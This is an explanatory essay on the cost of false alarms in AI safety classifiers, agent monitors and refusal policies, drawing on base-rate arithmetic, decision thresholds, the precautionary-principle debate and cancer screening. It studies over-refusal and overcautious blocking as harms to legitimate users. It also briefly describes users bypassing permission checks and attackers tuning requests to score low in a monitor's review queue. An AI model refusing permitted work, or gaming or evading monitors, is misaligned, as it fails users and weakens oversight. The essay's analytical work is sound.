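# The Hidden Costs of False Alarms in AI Safety Monitors and Refusal Policies

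## False alarms, misses and the arithmetic of rare harms

Companies that offer AI models to the public build safeguards to stop the models from helping someone plan a cyberattack or wiping a customer's database by mistake. A safeguard can make two kinds of error. It can let a harmful case through, which is a miss (or false negative), or it can block, flag or report a harmless one, which is a false alarm (or false positive). A single miss can be catastrophic, which is the usual argument for caution, while a single false alarm usually does little harm, such as leaving a student without an answer. But there can be an enormous number of false alarms, and they also lead to some misses later.

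### Where a false alarm can arise

Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, but the models sometimes decline requests they should have answered. Researchers call this over-refusal.

Many services also run a safety classifier, a separate automated system that reads the model's inputs, outputs or internal states and blocks whatever it scores as too risky. A user may not be able to tell a classifier's block from the model's own refusal, but the two have different causes and fixes. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), a benchmark of high-risk medical questions, put classifiers in front of a language model to block questions they scored as unsafe. Two of them, Llama-Guard and ShieldGemma, each blocked more than 98% of the harmful questions, so a test with only harmful questions would have rated them about equal. But Llama-Guard also blocked 6.4% of the harmless clinical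 questions (64 in all), compared with 1.3% for ShieldGemma.

A flagged request does not have to be refused. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent flagged requests on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, as a fallback. Users still got an answer, but not from the model they had chosen. According to Anthropic's help page for later models, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger them. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back.

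AI agents run commands and edit files as well as answering questions, so they need a different kind of check. An agent monitor reviews the agent's actions or reasoning and can stop it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a monitor for the company's coding agent, in which a classifier reviews each tool call (an action the agent tries to take) and blocks those that look destructive or irreversible. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for permission.

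Finally, a safeguard can escalate a flag, which means passing it to someone with power to act, such as a reviewer, an account team, a school or the police. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that OpenAI had begun routing chats with signs of acute distress to a different model and planned to let people add trusted contacts. A mistaken call to a relative or a police officer would do much more harm than rerouting a chat by mistake, which barely affects the user.

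### The rates, and one example in full

Four quantities describe how a safeguard performs. The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that it catches; doctors call it sensitivity and computer scientists call it recall. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone. The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful. The positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of alarms that are true. It follows from the other three by Bayes' theorem:

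$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{\text{base rate} \times \text{detection rate}}{\text{base rate} \times \text{detection rate} + (1 - \text{base rate}) \times \text{false positive rate}}$$

The numerator is the share of all cases that produce a true alarm, and the denominator is that share plus the share that produce a false alarm.

A hypothetical service has 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are harmful. Its safeguard detects 80% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

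| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless sessions | about 1,000 | about 998,900 | 999,900 |
| All sessions | about 1,080 | about 998,920 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 1,080 alarms, 80 are true, or about 7%. The other 1,000 flagged people who were doing nothing harmful. Those false alarms make up only 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless sessions, so the safeguard is 99.9% specific, but they are 93% of all alarms. A company describing its product will tend to cite the 99.9%, while the person who reviews the alarms deals mostly with false ones.

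If the safeguard caught all 100 harmful sessions, the share of alarms that are correct would rise only from 7% to 9%. Cutting the false positive rate tenfold instead, to 0.01%, would raise that share to 44%. The absence of an alarm can also seem more reassuring than it should, because 99.998% of sessions without one are harmless even though the safeguard missed one harmful session in five.

The safeguard produces about twelve false alarms for each true one, but that ratio alone doesn't settle whether it is worth having. Whether twelve is too many depends on how much harm a miss would do. That is a question of where to set the threshold, the level of suspicion above which the safeguard acts.

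### Axelsson's argument

Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) is the best-known statement of the problem for automated monitors. Axelsson considered software that watches a computer system's logs and raises an alarm at signs of a break-in. He imagined a small installation that has a couple of dozen users and writes 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so 2 in every 100,000 records belong to an attack.

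With perfect detection and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of the alarms would be true. If the detection rate fell to 70%, that share would drop only to 58%. But if the false positive rate rose to 1 in 1,000, which still sounds strict, only around 2% of alarms would be true even with perfect detection. Axelsson wrote that by then people would no longer care when the alarm went off.

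He concluded that an intrusion detector is limited more by its false alarm rate than by its ability to recognise an attack. Operators should therefore measure false alarms against the number of intrusions they expect, not the number of false alarms that were theoretically possible. His base rate was an assumption, and he called such probabilities subjective. Still, when he compared published test results with his target, several detectors missed it by a factor of ten to a thousand, though a few of the best came close.

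The fallacy in Axelsson's title is ignoring the base rate when reading a test result. He illustrates it with a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000 and a test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives a less extreme example from breast cancer screening. With 80% sensitivity, 90% specificity and a base rate of 1%, only about 7% of women who test positive have cancer, and physicians asked for that number often give the sensitivity instead. Screening can also find a real cancer that would never have hurt the patient, but that is overdiagnosis, not a false alarm. The mammogram's false positive rate is a hundred times that of the safeguard in the worked example, but the share of true alarms is about the same because cancer in that group is a hundred times as common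 as harm in those sessions.

Tests of AI monitors often hide the effect of low base rates, because researchers tend to use test sets that are half harmful and half harmless. *StepShield* (2026) tested monitors on 216 runs by coding agents, of which 108 contained a harmful step. The best monitor, a language model prompted to review each step, had a detection rate of 95.4% and a false positive rate of 5.6%. About 94% of its alarms on the test set were true, but at a base rate of 8.1%, 60% would be. For a rule-based monitor that searched for suspicious code patterns, about half of the alarms on the test set were true, and only 9% would be at the 8.1% base rate.

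Even the 8.1% share of harmful runs in the paper's own collection, which a language model generated, looks too high for a working product, where one harmful run in twelve would be worrying. If only 1 in 10,000 runs were harmful, as in the worked example, about one in 590 of the same language-model monitor's alarms would be correct.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests how well models predict, from an agent's early, innocent-looking steps, whether it will go on to do something unethical. Its 1,000 examples come in ethical and unethical pairs, and the score is F1, which combines detection rate and positive predictive value. A monitor that flags everything in such a half-and-half set scores 0.667. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, got that score in all five subject areas, very likely by flagging everything. This put it well ahead of every dedicated safety model tested, although in a real service such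 a monitor would stop every user.

### A rate of what?

A published rate means little unless the reader knows its denominator. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but only 0.01% of messages do. For suicidal planning or intent, it estimates 0.15% of weekly users and 0.05% of messages, though the user and message definitions differ slightly. These figures estimate how common the problems are rather than how often a safeguard errs, but the choice of denominator affects error rates too.

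Alarms add up over a session. A summary by gu-log (2026) of Anthropic's evaluation of auto mode gives a false positive rate of 0.4% per tool call, measured on 10,000 real calls. If errors struck independently, a session of 25 calls would have about a 10% chance of at least one false block, and a session of 100 calls about a 33% chance. Real errors probably cluster, which would lower both figures. At one customer, the payroll company Gusto, Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions include a denial. Somebody could quote the 0.4% and somebody else the 10%, and a reader might well think they were describing different products. (Some of Gusto's denials were presumably correct, so the 10% is not a false positive rate at all.)

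*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines false alarm risk as the probability that the monitor raises an alarm at any step of a safe sequence. A safe sequence with forty alarms therefore counts the same as one with a single alarm. This definition suits a monitor that ends the session at the first alarm, but it would understate the nuisance of one that keeps interrupting.

The meaning of a rate also depends on which stage of a system it describes. The same gu-log summary gives 8.5% for auto mode's first stage alone, where a flag does not yet settle the outcome. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar cascade for chat. In one version, a lightweight classifier read everything and passed about 10% of traffic to a more accurate one, so the 10% does not measure how many users were blocked.

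Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system flags 0.05% of production traffic, which they compare with 0.38% for the previous generation. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports the earlier number as the rise in refusals across 5,000 sampled conversations, or about 19 of them. If the newer figure counts single requests, part of the improvement comes from the change in unit, since a conversation with ten requests has ten chances to trigger the classifier. Neither number is strictly a false positive rate, because both can include requests that deserved a block. This makes little difference when harm is rare. In the worked example, the safeguard flags 0.108% of all sessions, and its false positive rate is 0.1%.

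The numerator, the count of false positives, can also be misleading. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defines a false positive as a classifier firing on content outside its scope. That scope includes dual-use topics such as virology and toxicology, which have uses in both medicine and weapons. So if a vaccine researcher who means no harm asks about a pathogen and is moved to the weaker model, the company does not count it as a false positive. Anthropic also blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely benign, and says openly that it does so because misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

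### Four kinds of cost

A false alarm blocks a harmless person, takes up a reviewer's time, weakens the response to later alarms, and pushes some users towards tools with fewer safeguards. The blocks are easy to count because each one is logged, but the other effects are usually hidden.

A count of blocked requests doesn't show that users are charged for some of them. In the categories where it reports its lowest false positive rates, Anthropic bills for some requests that its classifiers stop before the model has produced any output. It does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, but a harmless user whose request is blocked in one of those categories still pays for it.

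Reviewing the 1,080 alarms in the worked example at five minutes each would take 90 hours, about 83 of them spent on harmless sessions. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the resulting dilemma, in which acting on every signal is expensive but ignoring the signals makes the system useless. Papers that report a classifier's accuracy rarely include these hours, which appear in a staffing budget if they are recorded at all.

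People who see many alarms that needed no action may start responding to all alarms more slowly or less carefully, which hospitals call alarm fatigue. Axelsson assumed that a security officer could tolerate half of all alarms being false. He acknowledged that nobody had tested this in computer security, and studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested to him that most operators would lose faith in the device well before false alarms reached that share. He also repeated a 1948 source's advice to burglars, which was to tackle an electronic alarm during the building's normal working hours, when staff are used to it going off for nothing. This problem goes unnoticed until someone ignores a true alarm, and then it looks like human error.

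Some users bypass safeguards. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and Gusto adopted auto mode because tiresome prompts were pushing its engineers to do the same. Anthropic can count these users because they still use its product. But if a user takes a blocked question to another company's model, the original provider has no record of the switch and just receives one fewer complaint.

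## Where to set the threshold, and how a cautious one can catch less

The right threshold depends on what the two errors cost. Let $C_{FA}$ be the cost of a false alarm, $C_{miss}$ the cost of a miss and $p$ the probability that a particular case is harmful, and count a correct decision as costing nothing. If the safeguard acts, the expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_{FA}$, because the case is harmless with probability $1-p$. If it does nothing, the expected cost is $p\,C_{miss}$. Acting is cheaper when $p\,C_{miss} > (1-p)\,C_{FA}$, which rearranges to

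$$p > \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA} + C_{miss}}$$

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the safeguard should act when the chance that a case is harmful is above 50%. If a miss is 99 times as bad, it should act above 1%, and if a miss is a million times as bad, it should act above about one in a million. Weighing the two errors this way can therefore justify a very cautious safeguard, and a company that blocks requests it believes are almost certainly innocent isn't necessarily making a mistake.

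The damage from a false alarm depends on the response, so a service that can respond in several ways needs a threshold for each. Suppose stopping a harmful session does 1,000 units of good. If moving a harmless user to a weaker model does 1 unit of damage, the service should switch models whenever the probability that the session is harmful exceeds about 0.1%. If a police visit to the wrong person does 500 units of damage, the service should not involve the police until that probability reaches about 33%.

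### Adding a test or a reviewer

Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat someone who may or may not be ill. In *The threshold model revisited*, the loss from a miss is the benefit a sick patient would have had from treatment, and the loss from a false alarm is the harm treatment does to a healthy one. Thresholds vary a lot between diseases. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, clinicians may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be nearly certain that a suspicious spot on the lung is cancer before they start chemotherapy.

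Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) extended the rule to doctors who can order a test first. They derived two thresholds. Below the lower one the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above the upper one the doctor should treat without testing. In between, the doctor should test and follow the result. Suppose the test costs $t$ in money, delay or risk, and has detection rate $d$ and false positive rate $f$. The expected cost of testing is then $t + p(1-d)\,C_{miss} + (1-p)f\,C_{FA}$. Setting this equal to the cost of doing nothing gives the lower threshold, and setting it equal to the cost of treating gives the upper one:

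$$p_{lower} = \frac{f\,C_{FA} + t}{f\,C_{FA} + d\,C_{miss}} \qquad p_{upper} = \frac{(1-f)\,C_{FA} - t}{(1-f)\,C_{FA} + (1-d)\,C_{miss}}$$

For an AI service, the test could be a human reviewer. Say that a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, a review costs a tenth of a false alarm, and the reviewer catches 90% of harmful cases and wrongly condemns 10% of harmless ones. Without the reviewer, the service should block everything above 1%. With the reviewer, it should ignore cases below 0.2%, review those between 0.2% and 7%, and block outright only above 7%. The reviewer makes it worth looking at cases that were too innocent to block, and also spares some users whom the simple rule would have blocked. (Two-stage classifiers follow the same logic, with a second model as the reviewer.)

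### The rule in terms of evidence

Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar and psychologists later adopted, states the rule in terms of evidence. The likelihood ratio $L$ is how many times more often a given piece of evidence turns up in harmful cases than in harmless ones. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a case is harmful are the odds before seeing the evidence multiplied by $L$. With a base rate of $b$, the safeguard should act when

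$$L > \frac{1-b}{b} \times \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{miss}}$$

In the worked example, 100 of 1,000,000 sessions are harmful, so the first factor, the ratio of harmless to harmful sessions, is 9,999. If a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the safeguard should act only on evidence that is about 10,000 times as common in harmful sessions as in harmless ones. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, a ratio of 10 is enough.

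With a cost ratio of a million, the required likelihood ratio falls to 0.01. The safeguard should then block every session unless its contents are at least 100 times more typical of harmless sessions than of harmful ones. Few companies would run a service this way. A company that claims a million-to-one cost ratio but blocks only a small fraction of its traffic must think that harm is much rarer than 1 in 10,000, or think that its blocks prevent only part of the harm, or not believe the ratio.

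The rule also requires real probabilities, which classifier scores often aren't. If developers train a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, a score of 99% can mean an actual probability of harm of only about 1% at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, as in Axelsson's disease example. Charles Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) includes a theorem on how to change the share of harmless examples in a training set so that a standard classifier accounts for unequal costs. But Elkan also argues that this rebalancing has little effect on the classifiers some standard methods produce. It is usually simpler to correct the probabilities and then set the threshold explicitly.

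### When responses fall

All of this assumes that someone acts on every alarm. In practice an alarm often only asks a person to do something, and evidence from hospitals and laboratory experiments suggests that people respond less when most alarms are false. A more realistic model has a third factor:

$$\text{harm caught} = \text{harmful cases} \times \text{detection rate} \times \text{share of alarms acted on}$$

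The table compares two settings for the worked example. The response shares, 90% and 50%, are assumptions chosen to show how the model works.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 80% | 95% |
| False positive rate | 0.1% | 2% |
| Alarms | about 1,080 | about 20,090 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 7% | 0.5% |
| Share of alarms acted on (assumed) | 90% | 50% |
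| Harmful sessions caught, of 100 | 72 | about 48 |

The lower threshold detects 15 more harmful sessions than the higher one but stops about 24 fewer. For the lower threshold to match the higher one's 72 stopped sessions, people would have to act on about 76% of its alarms (72 divided by 95).

If responses did stay fixed, lowering the threshold would add about 19,000 false alarms and detect 15 more harmful sessions, so it would be worthwhile if a miss were more than about 1,270 times as bad as a false alarm. Once responses fall to 50%, the lower threshold produces more false alarms and more misses, so it is worse however the two are weighted, and people who think misses are catastrophic should oppose it most.

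The more cases a safeguard already detects, the less a lower threshold can add, and the smaller the fall in responses needed to cancel the gain. Raising the detection rate from 80% to 95% increases the number of detected cases by 19%, and a 16% relative fall in responses cancels that. Even perfect detection would increase it by only 25%, so a fall of more than a fifth would outweigh any possible gain. For a safeguard that already detects 95% of cases, a fall of more than 5% would do the same.

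The number of real problems caught depends on the share of *true* alarms that people act on. If reviewers can recognise a false alarm at a glance, they might dismiss half of all alarms and still act on nearly every true one, so the lower threshold would work as intended. The model gives 48 only if reviewers neglect true and false alarms alike. This is probably the weakest point in arguments from alarm fatigue, since the overall response rate can fall just because people correctly ignore more false alarms.

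An automatic block needs no response, but users can still avoid it, so the third factor for automatic safeguards is the share of harmful sessions that still run under the safeguard. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions bypass permission checks. If the same share of harmful sessions bypassed a safeguard with 95% detection, it would catch 71 of every 100, compared with 80 for a safeguard with 80% detection that nobody bypassed. The real effect could be larger, because people with bad intentions have more reason than others to bypass a safeguard, or smaller, because an engineer who bypasses prompts out of impatience may be doing low-risk work.

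### When there are too few reviewers

A lower threshold can also catch fewer harmful sessions even when no reviewer gets tired or careless. Suppose the service has time for 2,000 reviews, and its reviewers recognise every harmful session they see. With the higher threshold, they can review all 1,080 alarms and catch 80 harmful sessions. The lower threshold produces about 20,090 alarms, so they can review only a tenth. If they take them in order of arrival, they catch about 9 of the 95 harmful sessions the safeguard flagged. At five minutes per review, checking every alarm would take about 1,670 hours with the lower threshold, compared with 90 hours with the higher one.

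Ranking the alarms by suspicion removes most of this loss. If both settings use the same score, the 1,080 most suspicious alarms under the lower threshold are the ones the higher threshold would have raised, and they include 80 harmful sessions. The reviewers then have 920 reviews left for the other 19,000 or so alarms, which should turn up about one more harmful session. The total of about 81 is slightly more than they catch with the higher threshold.

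So if there are too few reviewers, it makes sense to sort the queue by score before considering a higher threshold. But sorting requires a graded score, and some safeguards only output yes or no. Sorting also works less well against an attacker who has learned to write requests that score just above the threshold, since these go to the bottom of the queue. About one alarm in 14 is real at the top of the sorted queue, compared with about one in 1,270 further down, where reviewers could easily stop paying attention.

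### Moving the threshold or improving the detector

Changing a threshold reduces either false alarms or misses and increases the other. McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) explained this to doctors for tests that give a number rather than a yes or no. The doctor can choose the cutoff, and each cutoff has its own sensitivity and specificity. The best choice depends on whether the doctor cares most about limiting harm to health, limiting financial costs or getting information from the test.

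An ROC plot shows all of a detector's possible settings. As *Cost Curves* (2006) describes it, the false positive rate is on the horizontal axis and the detection rate is on the vertical one. Lowering the threshold moves the operating point up and to the right along a curve that usually flattens. In the worked example, the first 0.1 percentage points of false positives add 80 points of detection, and the next 1.9 points add only 15.

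A better detector has a higher curve, meaning it catches more harmful sessions at the same false positive rate. If engineers could raise detection to 95% while keeping the false positive rate at 0.1%, the service would have about 1,095 alarms, of which 9% would be true. Reviewers who act on 90% of the true alarms would catch about 86 harmful sessions, compared with 72 before. A company can announce that its safeguard now catches 95% of attacks whether it improved the detector or lowered the threshold, so readers need the false positive rate to tell which it did. If false positives rose along with detection, the company may just have lowered the threshold.

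### The dispute over the precautionary principle

Some people would refuse to weigh costs when the harm could be catastrophic. They appeal to the precautionary principle, which in its strong forms requires action against a possible serious harm before anyone has proved it will occur. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known argument against it in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003).

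Sunstein accepted weak forms of the precautionary principle, such as the 1992 Rio Declaration's statement that a lack of full certainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. He also agreed that a 1-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves extremely serious attention, and that people reasonably pay to avoid small chances of large losses. He objected to the strong form, under which regulators must act on any plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high.

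Sunstein argued that the strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, because it forbids any step that might cause serious harm, and precautions can cause serious harm too. They may take away a benefit, as when slow drug approval keeps a useful medicine from patients, or they may replace one risk with another. Strict limits on arsenic in drinking water, for example, could make public water so expensive that people dig private wells, which may contain much more arsenic. If doing nothing is also risky, the principle forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between. Sunstein thought it seems to give guidance because people look at only some of the risks, usually the new or memorable ones, and overlook the benefits they would lose.

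Sunstein's argument depends mostly on its second premise, which is an empirical claim about each case. Some precautions have trivial side effects, and in those cases both the strong principle and a cost-benefit analysis give guidance. The argument is strongest where the precaution creates a risk of the same kind as the one it prevents. A plausible example is a cybersecurity classifier that is meant to prevent break-ins but blocks someone from fixing a vulnerability.

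Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) defend a narrower principle in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They distinguish ordinary harm from ruin, the irreversible destruction of a whole system, such as human extinction. A gambler who loses everything cannot place the next bet, however good it is.

Taleb and colleagues also argue that someone who accepts a 1-in-10,000 risk of ruin once will presumably accept it again. After 10,000 independent exposures, the chance of ruin is 63%, and after 50,000 it is over 99%. They add that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is effectively infinite and any non-zero probability of it outweighs every finite benefit. In their view, cost-benefit analysis then no longer works, and people should avoid the risk altogether. Uncertainty strengthens their case, because someone who distrusts the models has less reason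 to think that ruin is impossible.

If $C_{miss}$ is infinite, the threshold formula gives zero, and the safeguard should block everything that has any chance of being harmful. That is safe only if blocking carries no risk of ruin itself. Suppose a safeguard on biology questions has a tiny chance of stopping a researcher whose vaccine would have ended a pandemic. Blocking and allowing then both have an infinite expected loss, so expected loss can't be used to rank them. This is Sunstein's problem at a larger scale. Choosing between the two options requires comparing their probabilities of ruin, which takes the kind of estimate that an infinite $C_{miss}$ was supposed to make unnecessary.

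Bartha and DesRoches (2021) offered a more careful version in *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities*. In their model, a decision-maker first compares options by their risk of catastrophe and uses ordinary costs and benefits only to break ties. The model can therefore rank two options that both carry some risk of ruin. Stefánsson (2024), who criticises the model in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, says it satisfies every axiom of standard expected utility theory except continuity. Continuity means, roughly, that a small enough chance of a terrible outcome can be worth taking for an ordinary gain. A company that followed the model would have to block a million harmless users if doing so lowered the chance of catastrophe by one in a trillion.

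*On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson, 2019) notes that most defenders of the principle accept some trade-offs between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods, to avoid a charge of absolutism. Stefánsson proved impossibility results for two plausible versions of the principle, which show how hard it is to make them consistent with any such trade-offs. A defender can give up either the trade-offs or those versions of the principle, and the proofs alone don't settle which.

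Taleb and colleagues' argument doesn't apply to every AI safeguard, because they leave local harms to cost-benefit analysis. A deleted customer database is a local harm, and the customer can usually recover from it. Help with an engineered pandemic might qualify as a risk of ruin. Their argument would then support the setting that makes ruin least likely, which need not be the one with the most alarms. If the lower threshold in the worked example stops 48 harmful sessions and the higher one stops 72, someone who cared only about avoiding ruin would choose the higher threshold.

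### Deaths after Japan's nuclear shutdown

Japan's response to the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011 shows how a precaution can cause deaths. By May 2012 all of the country's reactors had stopped, and fossil fuels replaced them. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, estimated that the resulting rise in electricity prices led people to use less energy, which increased deaths during very cold weather. They concluded that the shutdown had contributed to more deaths than the accident had.

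A 2019 blog post with the same title as the paper, *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, quotes its main numbers. Higher prices caused at least 1,280 deaths from 2011 to 2014 in Japan's 21 largest cities, which have 28% of the population. For the accident itself, the paper gives 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation, or 1,362 in all. So the claim that the shutdown killed more people than the accident depends on deaths outside the 21 cities. If the rate was the same elsewhere, the national total would be about 4,600. The 2021 journal version dropped the comparison with the accident from its abstract.

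The blogger doubted that the precautionary principle had much to do with the shutdown and attributed it to public panic. A commenter on the post made a better objection. A precaution is meant to prevent the next accident, so the deaths it causes should be compared with the deaths from accidents that might have happened if the reactors had kept running. This is right, and the threshold formula makes the same comparison, but the shutdown still does badly by it. The 1,280 deaths come to about 320 a year, even without counting the rest of the country. To break even on lives, the shutdown would have had to prevent an accident as deadly as Fukushima roughly every four years. That would change if the prevented accident were much deadlier, or if the comparison included the value of evacuated land.

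Later work supports the direction of the finding but not the mechanism. He and Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, found that price rises explain only about 10 to 30% of the fall in electricity use. The government had also asked people, in large energy-saving campaigns, to set their air conditioners to 28°C or use fans instead. The savings targets varied by region, partly because some regions had relied more on nuclear power. Tokyo's target in the summer of 2011 was 15%, while Okinawa, which had no nuclear power, had none. He and Tanaka used these differences to estimate that the campaigns led to nearly 7,710 premature deaths a year, with the greatest risk in summer, whereas Neidell and colleagues had found no effect of prices on deaths in hot weather.

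Much of the harm in the larger number seems to have come from how Japan handled the shortage. The government could have closed the reactors without asking people to turn down their air conditioning, so the number is not a clean estimate of the harm from closing them. Germany responded differently after it closed about half of its nuclear capacity. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha found that coal plants and imported electricity mostly replaced the lost power, at a social cost of about $12 billion a year, over 70% of it from a higher risk of death.

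The two countries' cases count against the broader habit of treating the option that removes a visible danger as the safe one. They don't contradict Taleb and colleagues, who argued in 2014 that small amounts of nuclear power should be judged by cost-benefit analysis because the risks are local and well studied, but did not specify how much counts as small.

### When a lower threshold lets more harm through

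A precautionary threshold can be too expensive and still reduce harm. It backfires only if the total harm goes up. That should happen under any of these conditions, each of which a company could check:

1. The share of true alarms that people act on falls by a larger factor than the detection rate rises. To measure this, the company can slip known harmful cases into the alarm queue at both thresholds and count how many the reviewers act on.
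2. Alarms outnumber reviews, and the reviewers take them in an order that has little to do with suspicion. The company can check whether the alarms they reach have higher scores than the ones they don't.
3. Enough harmful activity moves out of the safeguard's reach, because people switch it off or go to another service. The first kind of move shows up in the company's own logs. The second needs a survey or data from elsewhere.
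4. The extra blocks cause more harm than the extra catches prevent. Here the company has to follow up a sample of harmless people it blocked and find out what they did instead.

The catches also need weighting by severity, because in a simple count, a lower threshold that stops twenty more petty frauds but misses one more serious attack would look like an improvement.

The cleanest test would randomly assign users or review teams to the two thresholds. But with only 100 harmful sessions in a million, chance could easily hide a real difference, so the company would have to plant test cases. Planting too many would spoil the experiment, because reviewers who keep finding true alarms have less reason to stop looking.

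## Cancer screening: trials and population records

Cancer screening looks for a rare harm among people who are nearly all healthy, and it is the best-studied search of this kind. Researchers have randomly assigned hundreds of thousands of people to screening or ordinary care and followed some of them for more than 20 years. National registers record nearly every cancer, whether or not screening found it. So for several tests we know roughly how many false alarms people had and how many deaths screening prevented.

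Screening causes three main harms. After a false positive, a healthy person has scans or a biopsy that find no cancer. Overdiagnosis is the correct detection of a cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death. Treatment also does harm, mostly to overdiagnosed patients but occasionally to people with false positives. A biopsy usually identifies a false positive within weeks. It can't reveal overdiagnosis, because the tumour is a cancer and nobody can tell whether it would have stayed harmless, so an overdiagnosed patient will probably conclude that the test saved their life.

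### Why survival rates mislead

Suppose a man is diagnosed with cancer at 67, after developing symptoms, and dies of it at 70. If a test had found the tumour at 63 and treatment had made no difference, he would still have died at 70, but he would have lived for seven years after the diagnosis instead of three. Five-year survival among patients like him would rise from 0% to 100%, even though none of them would live longer. The four years between the earlier and later diagnosis are called lead time.

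Overdiagnosis raises survival rates too. If 1,000 people have a dangerous cancer and 400 are alive ten years later, survival is 40%. If screening then finds another 1,000 people with harmless tumours, all of whom survive, the rate rises to 70%, even though the same 600 people have died. Screening also tends to find slow-growing tumours, because they remain detectable for longer, and patients with these tumours live longer even without screening.

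A good trial therefore compares cancer deaths among everyone offered screening with cancer deaths among everyone in the control group, including people who never had a diagnosis.

### Thyroid screening in South Korea

South Korea started a national cancer screening programme in 1999. It didn't cover thyroid cancer, but clinics already had ultrasound machines and sold a thyroid scan as an extra for $30 to $50. *Korea's thyroid-cancer "epidemic"* (Ahn, Kim and Welch, 2014) reported that thyroid cancer diagnoses had risen 15-fold since 1993 while deaths from the disease had stayed flat.

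According to The ASCO Post's *South Korean Study Sparks Warnings About the Hazards of Overscreening*, nearly all of these patients had treatment. About two-thirds had a radical thyroidectomy, after which they needed replacement hormones for life. Among more than 15,000 Koreans who had surgery, 11% developed hypoparathyroidism, a hormone deficiency that disturbs calcium levels, and 2% had paralysed vocal cords. *A qualitative study of women's views on overdiagnosis and screening for thyroid cancer in Korea* reports more than 40,000 diagnoses in 2011. If all of those patients had surgery, the same complication rates would mean about 4,400 people with hypoparathyroidism and 800 with vocal-cord paralysis.

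The same study reports a ten-year survival rate of 98.6% for papillary thyroid cancer, the most common type. A clinic could have advertised that number as proof that early detection works, but Welch told The ASCO Post that if screening were saving lives, the death rate would have fallen or at least risen more slowly.

Flat mortality could also mean that thyroid cancer became more common while treatment improved just enough to offset the extra deaths. That would be quite a coincidence, and the size of the tumours suggests that screening explains the rise. MDedge's *Summaries of Must-Read Clinical Literature, Guidelines, and FDA Actions* describes a Korean study of 5,796 patients' records, which found that incidence rose from 6.4 to 40.7 per 100,000 people between 1999 and 2008. Tumours under 20 mm, which doctors found mainly by screening, made up 94.4% of the increase. Still, the review *Beyond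 Overdiagnosis* notes that no randomised trial has shown whether thyroid screening works.

Korea then partly reversed course. *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* reports that the Korean Thyroid Association had already restricted needle biopsies in 2010, and in 2014 a group of doctors publicly warned against screening. Incidence fell from a peak of 73 per 100,000 in 2012 to 44.1 in 2016, according to Korea Biomedical Review (2020). Because the peak came before the public warning, the warning can't explain the whole decline. Thyroid removals fell faster, from 70 to 22.2 per 100,000, so there were nearly as many operations as diagnoses in 2012 but only about half as many in 2016. The harm fell partly because doctors found fewer tumours and partly because they responded differently to the ones they found.

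Some evidence suggests that the correction went too far. *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea*, which covers 434,228 patients, found that mortality was lowest in 2013 and then rose until 2018, and it raises the possibility that doctors had begun to overlook high-risk cases. Part of the rise may be an artefact. Diagnosing harmless tumours lowers the number of deaths per patient by adding patients who would not die of the disease, so if the study used that measure, the rate would rise when doctors stopped diagnosing them.

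### Neuroblastoma screening in Germany and Quebec

The Korean evidence comes from comparing one country with its own past. For neuroblastoma screening, researchers compared children in screened regions with children in other regions, which makes it easier to separate the effect of screening from other changes.

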